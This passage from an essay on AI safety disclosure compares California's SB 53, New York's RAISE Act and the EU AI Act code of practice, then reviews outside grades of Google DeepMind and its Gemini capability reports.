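SB 53 lets Google choose its tests, set its own thresholds and decide whether a model has passed. Google can redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These descriptions should help outsiders distinguish an information hazard from a commercial secret. However, the law requires only a summary of the risk assessment, so a company could omit an awkward result without redacting anything. The law also prohibits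 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which deters lies but may make lawyers more cautious about every sentence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is trivial for Google, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more.

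The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Google has signed. Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for the code, with sections on the contents of these reports, the timing of updates and the use of independent assessors.

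The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under the code, companies are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore know the CBRN totals that Google left out of its public reports. Telling only regulators would be good for hazardous details, which they can check without helping an attacker, but less satisfactory for merely embarrassing findings, which academics and customers would never see.

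None of these laws gives researchers a right to publish. A team that discovers a new jailbreak, or shows that Gemini is less safe than Claude, still needs the company's approval to release a paper about it. The laws could encourage Google to put safety findings into official reports, where managers control the summary, rather than into papers with named authors and full methods. SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but it would do little for the London staff whose contracts forbid criticism.

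### How outsiders grade Google

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. In the two editions published in 2025, Google DeepMind improved but stayed behind its two main American rivals.

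| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |

The figures in brackets use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4. Google DeepMind's gain of 0.32 points was the largest of the three. The grades combine many things, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better reporting, and the panel of experts differed between the two editions. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little can also score worse than one that tests less but describes its tests well. This is a flaw for judging which model is safest, but not for judging how much a company discloses.

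In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that AI companies published evaluation results but mostly failed to explain why those results showed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Google's later report on Gemini 3 Pro partly meets this objection for cyberattacks, because a reader can follow how 11 solved challenges led to an alert and how 13 failed attacks led Google to decide that the model was below the CCL. For biological weapons, the reader still has to trust Google's experts, because the report doesn't give the number of useful answers they found or the number that would have changed their minds.
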